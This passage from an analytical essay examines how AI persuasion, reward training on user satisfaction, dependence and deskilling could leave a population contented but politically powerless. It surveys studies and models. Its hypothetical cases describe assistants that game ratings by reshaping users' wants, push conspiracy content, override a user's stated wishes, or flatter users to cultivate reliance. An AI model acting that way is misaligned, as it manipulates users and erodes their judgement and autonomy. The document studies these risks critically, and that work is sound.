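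Mercier's argument depends on people noticing when an adviser is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this by giving people several short conversations with an AI about questions in science, logic and probability. The AI always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the unreliable AI persuaded them 21% of the time and the reliable one 67%. Without that feedback, the unreliable AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

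These were difficult puzzles, and people usually know more about their own lives than about physics. They can tell whether the shops are full. But citizens get no such feedback on much of what a government does. If an AI adviser says that the system allots hospital beds fairly, or that no other arrangement would work better, even a vigilant person may never have anything to check the claim against.

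### What nobody has tested

The AI experiments tested brief conversations, which are a poor model of a lifetime under one persuader. Participants went home to newspapers, relatives and other chatbots, and their opinions drifted back. In a society where every source agreed, fewer influences would draw people back to their earlier opinions, and someone who had heard the same view since childhood might have no earlier opinion to return to.

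Nobody has tested what happens to people who talk to a persuasive AI every day for years, starting in childhood, with no rival source of information. The AI experiments had skilled and responsive persuaders but lasted minutes. The school studies covered years of childhood, but a textbook can't respond to a pupil's private doubts. The regimes in those studies also faced rival sources of information. Many East Germans watched West German television, and the Nazis held power for only twelve years, so every child they taught had parents who grew up before Nazi rule.

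Researchers have hardly begun to study repeated persuasion. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 12 points, 40% of any change survives each month, and the person has one such conversation a month. If every conversation worked as well as the first, the change would level off at 20 points, with 12 from the latest conversation and 8 left over from earlier ones. More frequent conversations could raise that level. But the tenth conversation might add almost nothing for someone who had already heard the arguments, and might have the opposite effect on someone who had grown tired of them.

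*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides records of 770 Italian adults who each talked to an AI once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety over mathematics. The records could show whether people's reported opinions shift more as the weeks go by. They can't establish how well repeated persuasion works, because the study had no comparison group that didn't talk to an AI, and the models had instructions to point out fallacies in people's arguments rather than persuade them of a fixed position.

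A ruler might not need to ban rival sources to be the only persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build persuasive AI could decide which positions their models will argue for. If a few systems handled most conversations, their owners could leave some views without a capable advocate. Any rival system that did get through could be a serious threat, because an opposition could use it on citizens the ruler had already persuaded. Among people who initially opposed the position they were about to discuss, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

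## How desires adapt to circumstances and can be shifted by AI systems

People's wants can also change when nobody is trying to persuade them. A man who can't afford to travel may lose interest in travel, and someone whose vote has never made a difference may come to find elections dull. Changes like these can help a ruler who did nothing to cause them. An AI system could cause them too, even if nobody designed it to.

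### Sour grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes he can't reach and declares them too green to eat. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster took the fox as his model for adaptive preferences, which are wants that have shrunk or changed to fit the options a person has. He used them to question the idea that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. The fox rejects the grapes only because he can't reach them, so his lack of interest can't justify keeping them from him. In the same way, if citizens of the comfortable country lost interest in governing because they had no chance to govern, a survey that found them uninterested would be a poor reason for leaving them out.

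In Elster's account of sour grapes, the fox stops wanting the grapes unconsciously, which relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster distinguishes this from character planning, in which a person deliberately trains himself to want what he can have, as Stoics and Buddhists try to do. For example, a runner with a ruined knee who sets out to enjoy swimming knows what she has lost and why she is changing. She and the fox may both end up content, and an observer who knew only what they want now could not tell which of them had chosen to change.

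Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning* that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. The fox presumably still likes sweet fruit and would eat the same grapes from a lower branch, so his contempt for the grapes he can't reach doesn't fit his other preferences. A citizen who calls politics a waste of time but argues all evening about the rules of his fishing club may have a similar mismatch. This test would miss a change thorough enough to alter his other preferences as well.

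### Satisfied people in bad conditions

The economist Amartya Sen saw the same problem in the way governments measure poverty. As the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Sen thought a hungry, sick and homeless person could still report being happy if he had learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". Philosophers raise a similar doubt about a slave who says he is content. A government that measured welfare only by happiness could improve its figures by lowering people's expectations. Sen preferred to ask what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities.

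The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of capabilities that every government should secure. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) admits that the list includes things many women have not wanted for themselves, and holds that some preferences are a bad basis for social policy. To avoid forcing anything on anyone, she asks governments to guarantee each capability but leave people free not to use it. The comfortable country gives everyone the legal right to found a party, but that right is hardly a capability if nobody has the skills or allies to exercise it.

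Robeyns reports mixed evidence on how common adaptation is. Tania Burchardt studied people born in Britain in 1970 and found that among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who chose to stay. David Clark looked at research on poor countries and found only limited support for the claim that people's wants adapt to poverty.

The philosopher Serene Khader accepts that adaptive preferences exist but thinks outsiders are too quick to see them. Her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes several mistakes they make. They may assume that a woman likes an option when she is only making the best of a bad situation. They may not notice that she is giving up one good thing to protect another. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV because refusing her husband could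 mean losing her income and her physical safety. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, gives the example of a teenage girl who leaves school and accepts the husband her parents propose. If girls who finish school can't find decent jobs, and marriage offers some security, she may be judging her prospects correctly. Other girls leave school because of violence there. A campaign to raise their aspirations would help none of these girls, and forcing them to stay in school could harm them. Khader therefore objects to saying that such girls lack autonomy. People use judgments about autonomy to decide whose choices deserve respect, and officials who think a girl lacks it have little reason to ask her why she is leaving.

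The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Khader goes too far in defending these women's autonomy. Treating them as lacking autonomy might be harmful, but that does not prove they have it. The reviewer also asks why anyone should call a preference adaptive if only the available options are at fault.

This dispute matters in practice for managed contentment because citizens can ignore an opposition party for different reasons. One may want a say in government but think the party is hopeless, and he might join once it had a real chance. Another may have stopped wanting a say, and would not join even then. Until that chance comes, the two behave the same way, so counting party members would not distinguish them. Khader's method is to talk with people about what a good life would require before deciding that their wants have adapted. This could reveal the difference, but it is slow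 and works only where people can speak without fear.

Khader also argues that people with adaptive preferences usually still want what is good for them in at least some parts of life. They may accept a low position at home but resist one at work. If she is right, even a population that has adapted to having no political power might keep habits of resistance that an opposition could build on.

### How a system can gain by changing its users

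The fox's desires adapted without help, but an AI system could cause the same kind of change in its users if its developers reward it for satisfying those users.

Developers often train AI systems on signs of satisfaction, such as clicks, purchases or high ratings. These signs depend partly on what the system offers and partly on the user's tastes, beliefs and mood, but what the system offers can also change the user's later tastes. Training treats signs of satisfaction as rewards and strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most, regardless of how. If a certain kind of content makes users easier to satisfy later, and training counts those later rewards, the system will learn to favour that content, even without any intent to manipulate users.

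An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Ines asks her assistant to help her follow the city council's plans. Each evening it can do that or offer her light entertainment, and she rates the evening out of 10. She gives evenings of council help a 6. At first she gives entertainment a 3, because she didn't ask for it. After four evenings of entertainment, she has lost interest in the council, and from then on she gives entertainment a 9.

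Over a week, helping Ines with the council earns the assistant 7 × 6 = 42 points, and entertaining her earns 4 × 3 + 3 × 9 = 39. Over a month of 30 evenings, helping with the council earns 30 × 6 = 180 points, but entertainment earns 4 × 3 + 26 × 9 = 246, because her rating for it rises from 3 to 9 after the first four evenings. An assistant trained to maximise a week's ratings would therefore help with the council, as Ines asked, while one trained on a month's ratings would entertain her and so make her easier to please.

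Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse the problem in general. A reward function is a rule that gives each action a score. Most methods for making AI do what people want assume that a person has one reward function and that it stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it vary with the person's state of mind, which they write as θ. In a simplified form, the total reward is

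R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + …

Here a₀ is the system's first action, θ₀ is the person's state of mind at that moment, and so on. A system can raise the total by choosing actions that suit the person's present state of mind, or actions that move the person into one where the scores are higher.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer. Each later one then scores +100, so a system that plans more than two steps ahead will always convert him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the average reward afterward is higher than the best average without it.

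Making a system plan less far ahead does not solve the problem, because it removes some kinds of influence and encourages others. A system that counts only the next click, for example, will keep serving clickbait even though it disappoints users later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this.

These constructed examples show which behaviour would earn the highest score, not what any company's system has learned to do. To discover such a strategy, a system would need long series of interactions with people or realistic simulations of them, but developers have often trained chatbots on ratings of single replies. The strategy works only if people's desires change and stay changed, but most of the effect of one persuasive conversation fades within months.

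A government could still get this result unintentionally by telling the system that runs public services to raise citizens' reported satisfaction. The system might learn, without the ruler or the citizens knowing, that citizens who don't care about policy are easier to satisfy.

### Which of a person's wants should count

Whether the assistant served Ines well depends on which of her opinions counts. Suppose that once she has lost interest in the council, she would give an evening of help with it only 2. The month then has three different scores:

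| Who judges the 30 evenings | Help with the council | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|
| Ines as she feels each evening | 180 | 246 |
| Ines with her original tastes | 180 | 90 |
| Ines with her later tastes | 60 | 270 |

Her original self would be appalled, but her later self would be grateful. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no way of acting is best under every reward function the person might come to have.

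An assistant judged by a user's original tastes can't improve its score by changing them. Those tastes make sense as a standard for detecting a loss of power, as in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, but an AI system that aims to satisfy them can trap people. For example, if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his wants, it would keep him believing and steer him back if he began to doubt.

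An AI system that serves people's original desires can even make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. An AI assistant judged by his original ambition should push him into poetry and keep him there.

Judging a system by a person's final opinion gives it more freedom to change what that person wants. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

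Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a serious fault in each. One uses the wants a person would have developed without the AI, which rules out helping him develop better ones. Another forbids the AI to influence how his wants develop at all, which in most of their examples means it can do nothing. A third treats one set of wants as correct, but someone has to choose that set. Their own proposal allows an action only if every possible version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no AI. Bob's two selves disagree so completely that this rules out everything except leaving him alone.

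The scores alone can't show whether such a change is acceptable either. A pupil who hates her first piano lessons and loves the later ones could give exactly the same scores as Bob, yet most people would thank her teacher. They would want to know whether the teacher was open about what he was doing and told her the truth, and whether she could have stopped. A system that learns only from scores has no information about these conditions.

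Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people can help friends whose wants are changing, even without a complete theory of how to do it. But an AI system that a whole country uses could shift everyone's wants in the same direction, whereas a friend's bad judgment affects one person.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

The largest study of how an AI assistant affects its users' judgement in practice examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had another AI model sort the conversations, so that no researcher read them. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

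- **Reality distortion**, in which the assistant encourages false beliefs, for example by confirming that a user's relatives and the intelligence services are plotting against him.
- **Value judgement distortion**, in which a user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, such as whether her partner is "toxic" and she should leave him.
- **Action distortion**, in which a user hands over decisions that depend on his values, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

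A transcript seldom reveals what somebody truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for distortion. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. Users mostly asked for this help themselves, with questions such as "what should I do?", and seldom argued with the answer.

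Researchers also found signs that some distortion had actually happened. In about 1 conversation in 2,000, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In about 1 in 5,600, users had acted against their own values, and often said so. After sending messages the assistant had drafted, some wrote that "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted, or judged something, against their own values. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. User ratings were therefore no help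 in detecting distortion that people had not noticed themselves.

High ratings don't prove that people were misled into liking these conversations, because, as Sharma and colleagues caution, the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People defer to doctors every day, and Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that conflict with a person's values. Someone who wants to be told what to do, and is glad of it later, may have got what he wanted. Insisting otherwise would dismiss his judgement in the way Khader warns against. But if the wish to defer is common, a ruler who wanted a contented population would need to change people less than Huxley imagined.

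The ratings are also weak evidence because people who leave feedback are not typical users, and they rated whole conversations. Nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that returned the decision to them. The study looked at single conversations, so it can't show whether anyone's values changed over months, and it did not address politics.

High ratings do not automatically shape the next model. Developers often train an assistant with a preference model, a second system that predicts which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts chosen to elicit disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and had the preference model choose from increasingly large sets of them. Its choices were disempowering about as often as random picks, so it neither favoured such replies, as the raw ratings might have, nor discouraged them.

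### Culture that no longer depends on people

People get many of their wants from the culture around them, and that culture could change without any AI system trying to please a particular user. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats beliefs, customs, values and art as variants that compete to spread. Until now, all of them, from recipes to religions, have survived only if people remembered them and passed them on. This gave people some protection, because practices that badly harmed their followers tended to disappear when the communities that kept them lost out to others. Helpful practices, such as good ways of settling disputes, tended to spread because their followers did well.

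AI could remove this protection, because machines can increasingly create culture, pass it on and choose what to pass on. An idea might then spread because it is easy for machines to reproduce, regardless of how it affects people. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the posts and articles became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

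AI could also speed up cultural change. Societies took years to learn to recognise spam and the addictive side of social media. A system that can test thousands of variations on a story or slogan would leave them less time to learn.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which human culture flourishes as never before while losing its influence. People might enjoy much of this. The paper compares it to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, where artists can now make more elaborate traditional work and reach wider audiences, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

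The belief that government is best left to others is an important case for managed contentment. In the past, a community that held this belief too firmly risked bad rulers or defeat by better-organised neighbours. If machines governed well whether or not anyone took an interest, the belief would do its holders no harm they could feel, and competition between communities would no longer eliminate it.

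One objection is that the old protection was never strong. *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that harmful customs have lasted for centuries by offering some benefit in return, so people may have less protection to lose than the argument implies. Another objection is that machine-made culture must still appeal to people as long as they choose what to watch and whom to talk to. That choice protects them from things they dislike, but less so from things they might like too much, such as an AI companion with endless patience. People could also use AI to spot manipulation and warn each other sooner, in which case their defences would speed up along with the threats.

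The hardest objection is that culture has always shaped what people want without their permission. *Gradual Disempowerment* concedes in a footnote that the modern Western view of individual freedom as a main source of meaning would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. Future citizens who did not care about governing themselves might find it just as strange. The paper argues that we can still compare how different cultures affect human welfare, but if welfare means health, safety and cheerfulness, the comfortable country would do very well.

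## Lost skills and growing dependence

A person may still want a say in how the country works but no longer know how to exercise it. Machines could cause this without changing anyone's wishes. People accept help because it saves effort, so they practise less, do worse on their own, and need the help more the next time. Adam Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later he follows every turn and could not work out the route alone, although he still wants to go to the same places.

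Deskilling means losing an ability through disuse, or never learning it because a machine does the task. Much of it is harmless. Few sailors today could find their position by the stars, but they can still see whether they have reached the right harbour, and books explain the old method. Sailors who could no longer recognise the harbour would be in much more trouble, because they could not tell when their instruments were wrong.

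Citizens governed by an AI system still need to be able to judge, organise and govern, so that they can check its work and replace it if necessary. Citizens who can't follow a budget can't tell whether the system's budget is a good one. If they have never run a committee, they will struggle to set up anything that could replace the system. Most research on AI and skills deals with much narrower tasks, such as fractions and medical examinations.

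### When the help stops

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this loop in three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. A randomly chosen group had a sidebar with the AI model GPT-5, which already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After the 12 problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. Participants got the same pay whatever they answered and could skip any problem, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

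The second experiment repeated the first with more people, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. These are the results after the AI had gone:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
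| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not those who got their answers from it. In the second experiment, they excluded people using a short test given before the AI was available, and the gap fell to 6 points. The overall difference in skipping also shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

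The harm was mainly to people who asked the AI for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mostly done this, and they went on to solve 65% of the test problems and skip 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so some of the answer-seekers' poor results may be due to differences in motivation or ability. Those who had the AI and ignored it solved 89%, although they had practised unaided, just like the group without AI. They were probably keener or more able, even though the groups' scores had not differed significantly at the start.

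Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might make people give up sooner. Someone who gets used to seeing problems solved in seconds may find unaided work more tiring. And people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they can do. Either would make them more likely to ask for help next time. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether participants would still have given up sooner the next day. Some may have given up simply because they were annoyed at losing the sidebar.

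*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in mathematics lessons at a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students attended four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Those with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students without it but scored 17% worse on a later test (KQED, *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*). Another group, whose version gave hints but withheld the answers, solved 127% more practice problems but did only as well on the test as students who had worked alone.

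Students who had used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work. This matters for the loop because people who don't notice they are falling behind have no reason to practise more.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a small experiment on adults by Shen and Tamkin, in which 52 software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and they had not finished significantly faster. Developers who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. The experiment shows that AI can stop people from acquiring a new skill, but it did not test whether they lose skills they already have.

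In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that participants asked a simulated AI assistant for help more often when requests cost less, and that those who asked did worse once help was no longer available.

AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points above the others' average of 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although a lead that small could be due to chance. The two groups had spent the same time studying, and most students who used AI had asked it to explain things. Only 9% of the users had just had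 it do the work. A week later, those students' unaided essays were no better than the essays of students who had never had AI.

Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found a gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. So help from AI does not inevitably lead to growing dependence. Much depends on whether people use AI to understand a task or to avoid it, and an assistant trained to please users may be unlikely to withhold an answer.

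### Months of use

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of records for 26,811 secondary school students in one county in central China. Over that time, the share of students using AI rose from almost zero to about 80%. The study compared the change in students' results after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never used it.

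After six months of using AI, students were getting homework marks 18% higher and spending about 45 minutes on each assignment instead of 64. But their marks in monthly exams, which they sat without AI, had fallen by 20%. The effect took longer to appear in the entrance exams for high school and college, which cover several years of work. After two years of AI use, scores were 24% lower on the high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college one.

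The losses came mostly from students who seemed to be having AI do their homework. About four in five established users finished their homework faster than the fastest students without AI. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam marks.

The study was observational and relied on students' own reports of when they had started using AI. Some might have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school. However, users and non-users had almost identical marks beforehand, and marks almost never fell by as much as 20% within six months among students who did not use AI. The loss is surprisingly large, given that Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI reduced total study time by only 5% to 6%. They suggest that homework is unusually valuable practice, and that students may have handed over other schoolwork to AI too. The harm shrank from about 25% after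 five months of use in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, perhaps because students and teachers were adapting.

The decline was hard to notice while it was happening. Homework marks were going up, and most teachers saw a student's results in only one subject. Strömberg and colleagues calculate that AI lowered the county's average exam mark by only 3.4% in the first two school years, because few students used it at first. By June 2025 the reduction had reached 9.9%.

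*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports no clear harm from AI help in a randomised trial in a course on mathematical proof. Homework marks rose by 2.56 points for the 75 students who got AI help earlier than the other 78, but on a midterm exam without AI they averaged 70.0, against 71.5 for the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, though a trial of this size might also miss a modest loss.

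A weeks-long study by Rani and colleagues found that people became less accurate on new questions they answered just after using AI. But as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out, the study had no comparison group without AI. AI companies' records can't settle the matter, because they mainly show what people do with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such data reveal little about what people are learning to do.

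### Experienced doctors

Even experts could lose skills they have had for decades. The best-known evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). The study followed 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, with an average of 28 years' experience, who look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that helps to detect adenomas, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. The share of unaided examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the change to 22.4% in the three months after.

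The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure between the patients in the two periods, but others may remain. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that AI deskills doctors.

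*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI and 39.5% while they had it. When they stopped using it, the share was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from the first stage after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage. Since AI had not helped them, they may never have come to rely on it.

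Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when they did the unaided ones, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, people could recover some abilities fairly easily, provided they had once learned them and still had opportunities to practise.

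### An adviser that can only talk

These studies don't show how far dependence could go over years with one adviser. Oberman's model offers a way to think about this. It describes an AI that can only send messages, which sounds safe because people are free to ignore it. Reliance is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, from 0 to 1, and it changes with each round of conversation:

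reliance next round = (1 − d) × reliance + g × (1 − reliance)

Here d is the rate at which reliance fades, and g is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, which Oberman calls cultivation. Cultivation affects only behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so each round adds less reliance than the one before.

Suppose that g is 0.05, d is 0.01 and a person starts with no reliance at all:

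| Rounds | Reliance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 59% |
| 50 | 80% |
| Long run | 83% |

Reliance levels off at g / (g + d), where each round's gain equals the amount that fades. It also fades more slowly than it builds. If the adviser stopped cultivating reliance after 20 rounds, it would take about 69 more rounds to fall by half.

An adviser might cultivate reliance to earn higher ratings later, much as Ines's assistant could gain by making her lose interest in the council. Oberman assumes that the adviser's only reward is the user's approval in each round. A message that builds dependence, for example by flattering the user, is slightly less useful than the best answer, so it earns less approval now. But Oberman also assumes that someone who has stopped second-guessing an adviser rates the same answer more highly. This fits the high ratings that Claude's users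 gave to many conversations in which they deferred to it.

In Oberman's worked example, a cultivating message loses the adviser 0.1 points of approval. Sent in the first round, it raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points of approval in each later round. Reliance does not fade during the session, and the adviser values each round at 95% of the one before. In a 15-round session, the discounted gains over the 14 later rounds total 0.097 points, which is less than the initial loss. A sixteenth round raises the total to 0.102, so cultivation becomes worthwhile. The adviser that maximises approval therefore never cultivates in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones, although its design and the way users rate it are the same.

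An adviser gains more from cultivating reliance when the relationship lasts longer. With no limit on the number of rounds, the adviser in this example would keep cultivating reliance until it reached about 47%. If the adviser valued each round at 99% of the one before, it would continue to about 90%.

This explains why checking an adviser once, before its release, gives little protection. Every message can look harmless on its own while reliance builds up over the whole conversation. Oberman considers two other safeguards:

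- **A memory reset** ends the relationship after a fixed number of rounds and starts again. If it comes soon enough, after every 15 rounds in the example, the adviser has no reason to cultivate. But it does not limit the adviser's influence within a session over someone who trusts it from the start.
- **A cap** is a limit on reliance that the conversation itself cannot raise, such as a rule that people must make some decisions without the adviser. It limits how much control they can lose from then on. But if the cap leaves enough room, the adviser still gains by cultivating reliance below it.

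The reset in the example also returns the user's reliance to zero. In practice, wiping a machine's memory would leave its user's habits intact, and someone who had consulted it for years might trust it again immediately.

Caps and resets don't reverse past harm or restore lost skills. A farmer who has sold his land on bad advice does not get it back when the adviser forgets him. The model leaves out the decline of people's unaided ability, which Oberman describes as a further loss that neither safeguard would prevent.

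A kind adviser would not solve the problem either, because someone used to following most of its advice could not easily resist if the advice changed.

The model is deliberately crude. The person in it can't learn from the advice, although Contractor and Reyes's students apparently did, and he becomes more reliant whether the advice is good or bad. He also has only one adviser, while real users can compare several. The percentages come from invented values, so they illustrate how dependence might build up but don't predict how dependent anyone will become.

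### From fractions to self-government

There is little direct evidence about political ability. In the Chinese schools, exam marks fell furthest in the social sciences, especially politics and geography, with an average loss of 27%. But a school politics exam mostly tests what students remember of the national curriculum, so a low mark doesn't show that someone would be bad at organising a strike.

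Running a political party or a town takes abilities that none of these studies tested, such as chairing a meeting of people who dislike each other, keeping accounts that others will trust, or noticing when an official hasn't answered the question. People learn these mostly by practising them together. If a machine settled every dispute before neighbours had to meet, they would get less practice. But they would probably still argue in families and sports clubs, which might preserve some of these abilities.

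The results on persistence may be more relevant, because political campaigns often fail for years before they succeed. If daily use of AI made people give up sooner, it could weaken their motive to take power back as well as their ability to do so. But the evidence is far from showing this, since a person who skips a fraction problem when she gets paid anyway might be very persistent about a cause she believes in.

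A country also doesn't need everyone to have political skills. In a population of ten million, a few thousand people who could draft laws and run ministries might be enough to start with. So how much skill the most able people lose may matter more than the average loss. In the Chinese schools, the third of students with the best marks before AI lost the most, 24% against 16% for the weakest third.

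Experience may offer some protection against losing skills. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work, but not junior lawyers'. If government works the same way, officials who already know their jobs might keep their skills while their successors never acquire them.

AI could also make political skills less necessary. A new party with no lawyer or accountant could ask an assistant to explain election law and keep its books. This would help amateurs most, and might let them challenge a government sooner. But they would need an assistant that would help them replace the system in power, and in the comfortable country their assistant might be part of that system.

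Any limit on dependence faces the same difficulty. As Oberman points out, the people who would enforce such a limit also use AI. An official might rely on the AI adviser to assess whether citizens were relying on it too much.

Schools can at least test what students can do without AI. The Chinese students' monthly exams revealed a decline that their homework had hidden. The comfortable country has no such test of self-government. Its budgets might improve every year while fewer citizens knew how to write one, and nobody would have a reason to check.

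## Drugs, brain stimulation and genetic change as means of satisfaction

Drugs, brain stimulation and genetic changes act directly on the brain, unlike films, lessons and advice, which people can turn away from. They might therefore make people content whatever their circumstances. The fictional model is Huxley's *soma*, a drug that cheers people up and still leaves them fit for work.

A real treatment could serve a ruler as *soma* does only if it kept people feeling better for years without giving them new energy for politics. It would probably also have to leave them able to look after themselves. But mood, desire, anxiety and initiative depend on partly separate brain systems, and a treatment that improves one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

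### Rats at the pedal

The American psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where an electrode had stimulated its brain. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that the experimenters then built a device that let the rat trigger the current itself, and that the rat worked hard to do so. Olds and Milner (1954) announced the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*.

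*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes rats that could step on a pedal to receive a pulse of electric current in the brain, lasting up to half a second. With the current off, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and about five times an hour after that. With the electrode in the back of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, they often pressed it 5,000 times an hour, and kept this up in daily sessions for months. One rat with constant access pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. To reach the pedal, well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and endured far more pain than rats that had gone a day without food would endure for a meal. According to *Dopamine and Beyond*, rats will choose this stimulation over food and water.

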